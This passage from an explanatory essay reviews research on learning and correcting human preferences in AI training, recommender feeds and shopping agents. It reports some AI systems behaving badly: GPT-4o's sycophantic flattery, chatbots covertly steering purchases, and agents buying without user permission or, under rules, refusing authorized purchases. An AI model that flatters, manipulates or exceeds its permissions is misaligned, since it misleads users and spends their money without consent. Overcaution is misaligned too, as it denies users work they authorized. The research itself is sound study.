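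Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, reverse the roles and try to infer the preferences of an AI adviser that may misread the menu. Asked for a paper from the economics literature, for example, it might recommend one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas first assume only that anything the adviser considers on one menu, it also considers on any menu that includes the first. Its recommendations may then reveal that it ranks x above y but nothing about where it ranks z. They also consider a stronger model that adds the converse, that if the adviser considers everything on a second menu that it considers on the first, the second menu includes the first. When the recommendations fit this stronger model, they reveal both the full ranking and how the adviser misreads each menu.

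Under suitable assumptions, difficult or mistaken choices can be more informative than easy, correct ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) identifies conditions under which an observer can learn from a person's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty exactly how that person trades off two kinds of error, even if the decisions aren't optimal. If a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, for example, this suggests that she considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who saw only her decisions about obviously sick or obviously healthy patients could not learn this.

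Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which there are rewards in two directions and a dangerous hole nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to an observer who knows they are an optimist.

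### Early attempts to model and learn biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for specific mistakes. The simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. They may be impatient in roughly the way Dan is, and they may wrongly believe that a closed noodle shop is open. Some foresee their own impatience and avoid temptation, while others don't. The program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience are, given the route a person takes.

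In one test, a person eats at a donut shop on two trips out of three. On the other, the person reaches a vegetarian cafe by a long detour that avoids a donut shop. A model that doesn't account for impatience infers that the person prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which does, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe.

The researchers compared this result with the opinions of 50 people who saw the same three trips. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is consistent with an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. The comparison also tests whether the program reasons like an onlooker, but not whether either is right about the person's preference. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed a better standard. Their model also defines the person's preference as what the person would want without the extra impatience,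 which is the long-run view that some economists dispute.

Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some people were rational, and others were shortsighted, impatient, overconfident or overcautious. Each type was simulated with and without random noise. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the goals each method inferred.

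| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume people are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume rationality with random noise | 80% |
| Learn the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learn the bias with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. After the researchers rearranged the walls, the method in that row predicted 72% of rational people's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming near-rationality, but it learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

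The network trained on known goals had to learn the bias, and it did worse than an exact method that assumed rationality when the simulated people were in fact rational. It obtained about 87% of the possible reward, compared with 98% for the exact method. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. Unlike Evans and colleagues, they could check the inferred goals against the true ones, but only because they used simulated people whose goals they had written themselves.

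### Language models as judges of error

More recent work uses language models, which have absorbed a great deal of writing about human mistakes, to supply the missing assumptions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, no longer give every comparison the same β. A language model estimates the probability D that bias explains a person's choice of answer, and the researchers then set

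β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. When β is close to 0, the noisy-choice formula gives both options a nearly equal chance of being chosen, whatever their rewards, so the reward model learns very little from that comparison.

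The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke about 30 kinds of bias. In a well-known question of this kind, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and labeled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

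A language model trained on these labels with a fixed β answered about 1.7% of new questions correctly. With the adjusted β, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training. The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognized each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For four biases where the judge did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point.

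The effect is large, but no human supplied the biased labels, and the "true" preferences were the answers the datasets marked as correct or least biased. The researchers also used those answers to choose k and θ. In the Linda problem, the rules of probability provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as a price list does for electricity. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. But such research often shows only that choices are inconsistent, as the mug experiment did.

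Reward models can also introduce errors that people don't make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines superficial features of responses, including wordiness. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but at −0.12 with people's choices. The researchers traced the problem to the training data and proposed adding artificial comparisons that penalize such features. The standard here is what people prefer when they see the responses, although those preferences may also be mistaken.

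A language model's assumptions may not be neutral either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The values these reward models showed differed systematically between the two families, and differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A developer who asks a language model which human choices are mistakes may therefore get an answer that depends partly on the model.

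### Asking people again after reflection

Developers can also ask people to reconsider their judgments. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to discuss people's judgments with them. In the first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples in an area with other agents' orchards and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. The language model guessed which features mattered to each participant and suggested others to consider. After the participant replied, the model predicted their judgments of new scenes.

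These predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective discussion. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it. The discussion used only four to six examples per person, but in the second study, simple neural networks trained on 30 of each participant's own decisions reached 79%.

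Blair and colleagues checked the predictions against each participant's own labels, which is a better test than using an answer key written by researchers. But participants gave those labels after the discussion, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. So the system may have succeeded partly by predicting opinions it had helped to form.

Experience can change a judgment without any such coaching. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people who used chatbots in their daily lives for two weeks. A browser extension asked them to rate their conversations at the time and again when a related email arrived. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants' ratings of their trust in an answer fell 32 times and rose 8 times. Trust was the only one of the five reported measures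 with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence from such a small group.

The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy described by ChatGPT, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Her later rating was better informed, which is a good reason to prefer it. Another participant became more critical partly because the repeated surveys made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim to know which rating is correct in general.

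Waiting for real consequences is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they judge a chatbot's advice. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, training on these judgments produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may not capture the complicated, long-term effects of advice.

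Someone still has to decide when to ask. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a sequence of events by whether the person endorses it at the end, using the preferences they have by then, and acknowledges that the answer depends on which end point is chosen. For the repealed policy, any date after the correction would work. But Joe's opinion of eating the cake may keep changing with his hunger, so no date is obviously right for him.

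## AI assistants and recommenders that act on corrected preferences

A shopping assistant has to act on some account of what its user wants, even though her behavior alone can't show which account is right. It can go by what she clicks on, what she asks for, what she says when she stops to think, or what it predicts she would want if she were better informed. These often agree, but developers have to decide which one the assistant should follow when they differ.

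Suppose Nadia decides one Sunday to cut down on sugar. She tells her AI assistant that she is giving up chocolate biscuits and will buy fruit bars instead, not knowing that the fruit bars contain more sugar. At ten on Thursday evening, she asks the assistant to add biscuits to her order.

| What the assistant serves | What it goes by | What it does on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Her clicks | She lingers over pictures of biscuits | Adds biscuits and shows her more of them |
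| Her request | She has asked for biscuits | Adds biscuits |
| Her considered view | On Sunday she gave them up | Reminds her of this, or leaves them out |
| Its prediction of her informed view | She wants less sugar, and the fruit bars have more | Warns her about the fruit bars |

The last two responses correct Nadia for different reasons. Leaving out the biscuits puts her plan ahead of her later choice, as some economists do with Norma's plan to eat salad. The warning about the fruit bars is based on a nutrition label, and it may even count in favor of the biscuits. If Nadia had asked the assistant on Sunday to refuse any later request for biscuits, refusing would be easier to defend, because she would have restricted herself, like the gamblers who lock their own accounts.

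### Learning from choices or from instructions

An AI assistant that follows a request literally can choose something the user doesn't want, because people leave a lot out of their requests. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveler never thought to rule out.

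One experiment tested whether past choices are a better guide than written instructions. In it, 267 US adults chose between 13 pairs of gambles and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent predicted 74% of their choices between new gambles when it had their earlier choices, and 71% when it had their instructions. With only two earlier choices, it did as well as with the instructions. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words, because instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. When people had to pick one of the two methods, they did not do significantly better than chance at picking the one that was more accurate for them.

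This is useful evidence about prediction, but Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose. An agent that copies someone's mistakes therefore scores well. Predictions based on choices had the largest advantage over those based on instructions among people whose choices often resembled Savage's first answers to the Allais gambles, one of which he later wanted to change.

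### When more engagement means less welfare

Social media companies mostly rank content by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. This would serve users well if they stayed only as long as they wanted to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

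Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. Suppose the user is watching videos. Each video is worth v̄ on average to the considered self, who could get W from doing something else. After each video, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. Once the considered self has had enough, further videos are worth nothing, but each one may still draw the impulsive self into the next, with probability p. The expected number of videos is

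1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the considered self is

(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time after that. The considered self foresees all this and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With v̄ = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the model gives these results:

| Chance that a video draws in the impulsive self | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
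|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 |
| 67% | 7 | 1 |
| 75% | 8 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a company keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, viewing will rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that viewing peaks at exactly the point where the user gains nothing, whatever the values of the other parameters, provided those values make the videos worth watching to begin with.

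The company can't detect the problem from viewing figures alone. If it had instead made videos that hold the considered self's interest for longer, raising q to 0.83 while p stayed at zero, the user would also have watched about 6 videos but gained about 3.6. Some temptation can also leave the user better off, when the videos that are hard to stop watching are also more enjoyable.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behavior as their preference. The model assumes that a user's considered, long-run self is always right, and it can't show how often real feeds work this way.

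### What users say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

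Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement therefore reflected users' stated preferences tolerably well overall but poorly for political tweets.

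Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by each user's stated preferences, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may still enjoy seeing their opponents insulted after they stop to think, so this correction doesn't solve the problem that Goodin wanted to solve by laundering. Breaking ties in favor of tweets without such attacks greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. This tie-breaking rule amounts to a mild input filter with a moral justification.

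The new ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. Rating twenty tweets in a row also involves only modest reflection. A feed based on more careful judgments of a larger pool of tweets might look quite different.

### When approval makes a model worse

A thumbs-up is a more deliberate signal than a click, but it can mislead developers too. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

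OpenAI had added a reward during training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. Before the launch, a small group of users had tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response.

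OpenAI made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Still, the case is a warning against treating approval as a considered judgment. Someone who has just quarreled with a friend may sincerely like an answer that takes their side, and regret it after sending the angry message it encouraged. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

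### Choice engines

In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) wants AI to correct people's mistakes more directly, through "choice engines" that make recommendations based on some information people give about themselves. The mildest version offers a menu of suitable options. A more paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks before someone picks a pension plan with high fees, and the most paternalistic might block that plan.

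Sunstein mainly argues that policies for everybody often affect the wrong people. He cites evidence that calorie labels have a greater effect on what people eat if they don't have self-control problems. A choice engine could help Lena, who overvalues soda, and leave Paul alone. It could also show a car buyer that paying $800 more for an efficient model would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. In one study he cites, buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that saved them a dollar in fuel, though other studies suggest that buyers pay attention to fuel costs.

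He can call low interest in future savings a mistake only if he assumes that people should care about their whole lives, allowing for a reasonable discount for delay. He openly accepts this view. Personal data could reduce the planner's ignorance that worried Whitman and Rizzo, but it can't justify this assumption.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity because people remain free to choose otherwise. Brendan McCord replies in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that whoever builds the engine decides what counts as a bias, and so defines the ideal chooser everyone should resemble. He also thinks judgment develops through use, so someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may lose the ability to tell when she should opt out, even though she is still free to do so.

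McCord supports this with a study in which high-school students who practiced with ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice work and 17% worse on a later exam without it. This result about learning school material may not carry over to knowing what one wants. How serious the worry is also depends on the decision. A shopper who never learns to compare the running costs of refrigerators loses very little, whereas someone who has never had to think about which job would suit her has missed a large part of running her own life.

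Sunstein himself also warns that an engine may have too little information about its users, have biases of its own, or serve a seller's interests. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and received ten techniques, including false urgency and a decoy option. He therefore wants the law to protect consumers, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

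### Agents that buy without asking

An AI agent that can spend money needs information about what its user will let it do, as well as what the user likes. For *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) built 270 cases from real histories of clothing purchases and hotel reviews. In each case, an agent had found a product and could buy it, ask first or decline. Fifteen people imagined themselves as the customer and chose the most they would let the agent do.

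In 37 of 63 judgments, people withheld permission to buy without asking, even when the product suited the customer, the information was complete, the price was normal and returns were allowed. Sixteen language models were much less cautious. They bought on their own in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had not authorized it, depending on the model. When the only problem was that the product didn't match the customer's taste well, they still bought it 89% of the time. They almost never exceeded a stated spending limit.

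These people were playing a part, so their answers may not match what they would allow with their own money. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the US, respondents were willing to let AI do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfillment wanted less automation, so some users seem to share a version of McCord's concern.

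So even if the assistant accurately predicts Nadia's informed preference, that is not enough to justify acting on it without asking. She might be glad to learn about the sugar in the fruit bars but object strongly if the assistant removed them without asking her.

### Changing the preference that serves as proof

Developers usually check whether a correction was right by asking the user afterwards. This check is much less reliable if the system has changed what the user wants. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

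Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) show in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that a later endorsement may reveal little. They marked a random fifth of the e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any steering.

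Everyone could then exchange the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and the share did not differ significantly between people the chatbot had persuaded and people who had used the search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it.

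This shows that people may endorse whichever option a system steers them to. It doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone, because the sponsored books were selected at random and so were probably no worse than the rest. Nudges raise the same problem of endorsement, as in the case of Mary, who would approve of either health plan once she had it, but a chatbot can also adapt its arguments to each person during the conversation.

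Repeated use weakens the check further. Suppose Nadia accepts 6 of every 10 dinners her assistant suggests. After a year of mostly pasta, she accepts 9. The assistant may have learned what she likes, or she may have come to like what it suggests, and her acceptance rate would be the same either way. Long-term satisfaction, the measure OpenAI wanted to emphasize, has the same weakness.

Judging the assistant by Nadia's original tastes would avoid this, but it would also penalize the assistant for any dish she tried and learned to love. Elster's test for adaptive preferences helps somewhat. If the suggestions stopped for a month and her taste for pasta faded, the suggestions were probably sustaining it. If the taste lasted, she might have discovered something she likes or merely formed a habit. A developer could also withhold suggestions from a random group of users and compare what they come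 to want with what other users come to want. This would show whether the assistant changes people's tastes, but not whether the change is good for them.

*Constructive Alignment* treats such influence as unavoidable, since people's values can change when they make a choice or are asked what they value. It proposes governing how preferences develop, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and the changes are well informed and free of manipulation. These aims are sensible, but the first again relies on an endorsement that the system may have influenced.

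### Reflection, instructions or values

One response to these difficulties is that an AI system should serve the preferences people have on reflection. This view explains what is wrong with an endless feed, and it fits Nadia's case well if she regularly regrets the biscuits. It works badly when her opinion depends on when someone asks her. It also gives the developer a reason to overrule what she is asking for now.

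A more cautious approach is to follow instructions and supply information. The assistant would add the biscuits, mention what Nadia said on Sunday and point out the sugar in the fruit bars. This resembles Whitman and Rizzo's friendly advice between equals. It leaves the decision to her, but it doesn't help someone who knows the facts and can't resist. Even an agent that follows instructions has to guess at what they leave out, as the flight to Washington shows.

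In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing preferences as the starting point with "thick models of value," which would represent what people care about, why, and how their values support one another. They argue that a preference ranking mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and leaves out people's reasons. Like Heath, they object that correcting preferences brings in outside standards.

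Reasons can help. If Nadia gave up biscuits to have more energy for her children, an assistant with this information could avoid treating a packet for her daughter's birthday party as a lapse. But Edelman and colleagues also need an outside standard, since their models have to separate legitimate values from fads and addictions. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. An assistant can use Nadia's reasons before the theory is complete, as long as it asks her for them and lets her correct its guesses.

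### Which safeguard answers which failure

The book experiment gives grounds for requiring assistants to disclose hidden steering, but disclosure alone did little to protect people. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, yet 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored." People became better at identifying the promoted books, but 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly below the 61.2% without labels. Labeling discloses a conflict of interest without removing it, so an assistant that claims to correct its users' mistakes should not also promote products to them.

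Easy override addresses agents that do more than their users allowed. Nadia should be able to put the biscuits back in one step, and an agent should ask before any purchase she can't return. She could also set rules in advance. When Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short card of rules inferred from one person's earlier judgments, unauthorized purchases fell to between 11% and 48% of the relevant cases. The agents also became too cautious, failing to make 36% of authorized purchases, up from 15%. The rules would need to be specific to the kind of purchase, because for the one person who judged every case, a pattern learned from clothing predicted decisions about hotels very poorly.

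An override helps only people who notice that something needs overriding, and the pension studies show how often people stay with a default. This is a reason to limit what an assistant corrects, and the same shopping study suggests where that limit should be. A separate model judged whether the product information answered the customer's concern, such as whether a shoe ran narrow, and agreed with the researchers' answer in 96% of cases. That figure overstates the model's reliability, because the cases were built to have clear answers. But when people judged how far the agent should go, they agreed with one another at only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An assistant can reasonably flag a wrong belief about the width of a shoe or the sugar in a fruit bar, but it has much less basis for deciding that Nadia's wish for a biscuit is an error.

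Outside checks are meant to catch failures that neither the system nor its users report. In the shopping study, models flagged the problem before making 60% of their purchases on missing or conflicting information. Blocking those purchases would have let the other 40% through, whereas the separate model caught them all. Under the most permissive instructions, it also interrupted the customer only about a quarter as often as a policy of always asking, though nobody has tried it in a real shop. At OpenAI, users who tried the sycophantic model liked it, and only the expert testers sensed a problem. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

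A check of this kind depends on the second model being independent of the first. Smart and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use language models in place of human judges, and worry that this will leave people fewer ways to contest the values built into AI. A second model can catch a missing fact about a shoe, but if it was trained on the same kind of ratings as the first, it may well share the first one's bias toward flattery.
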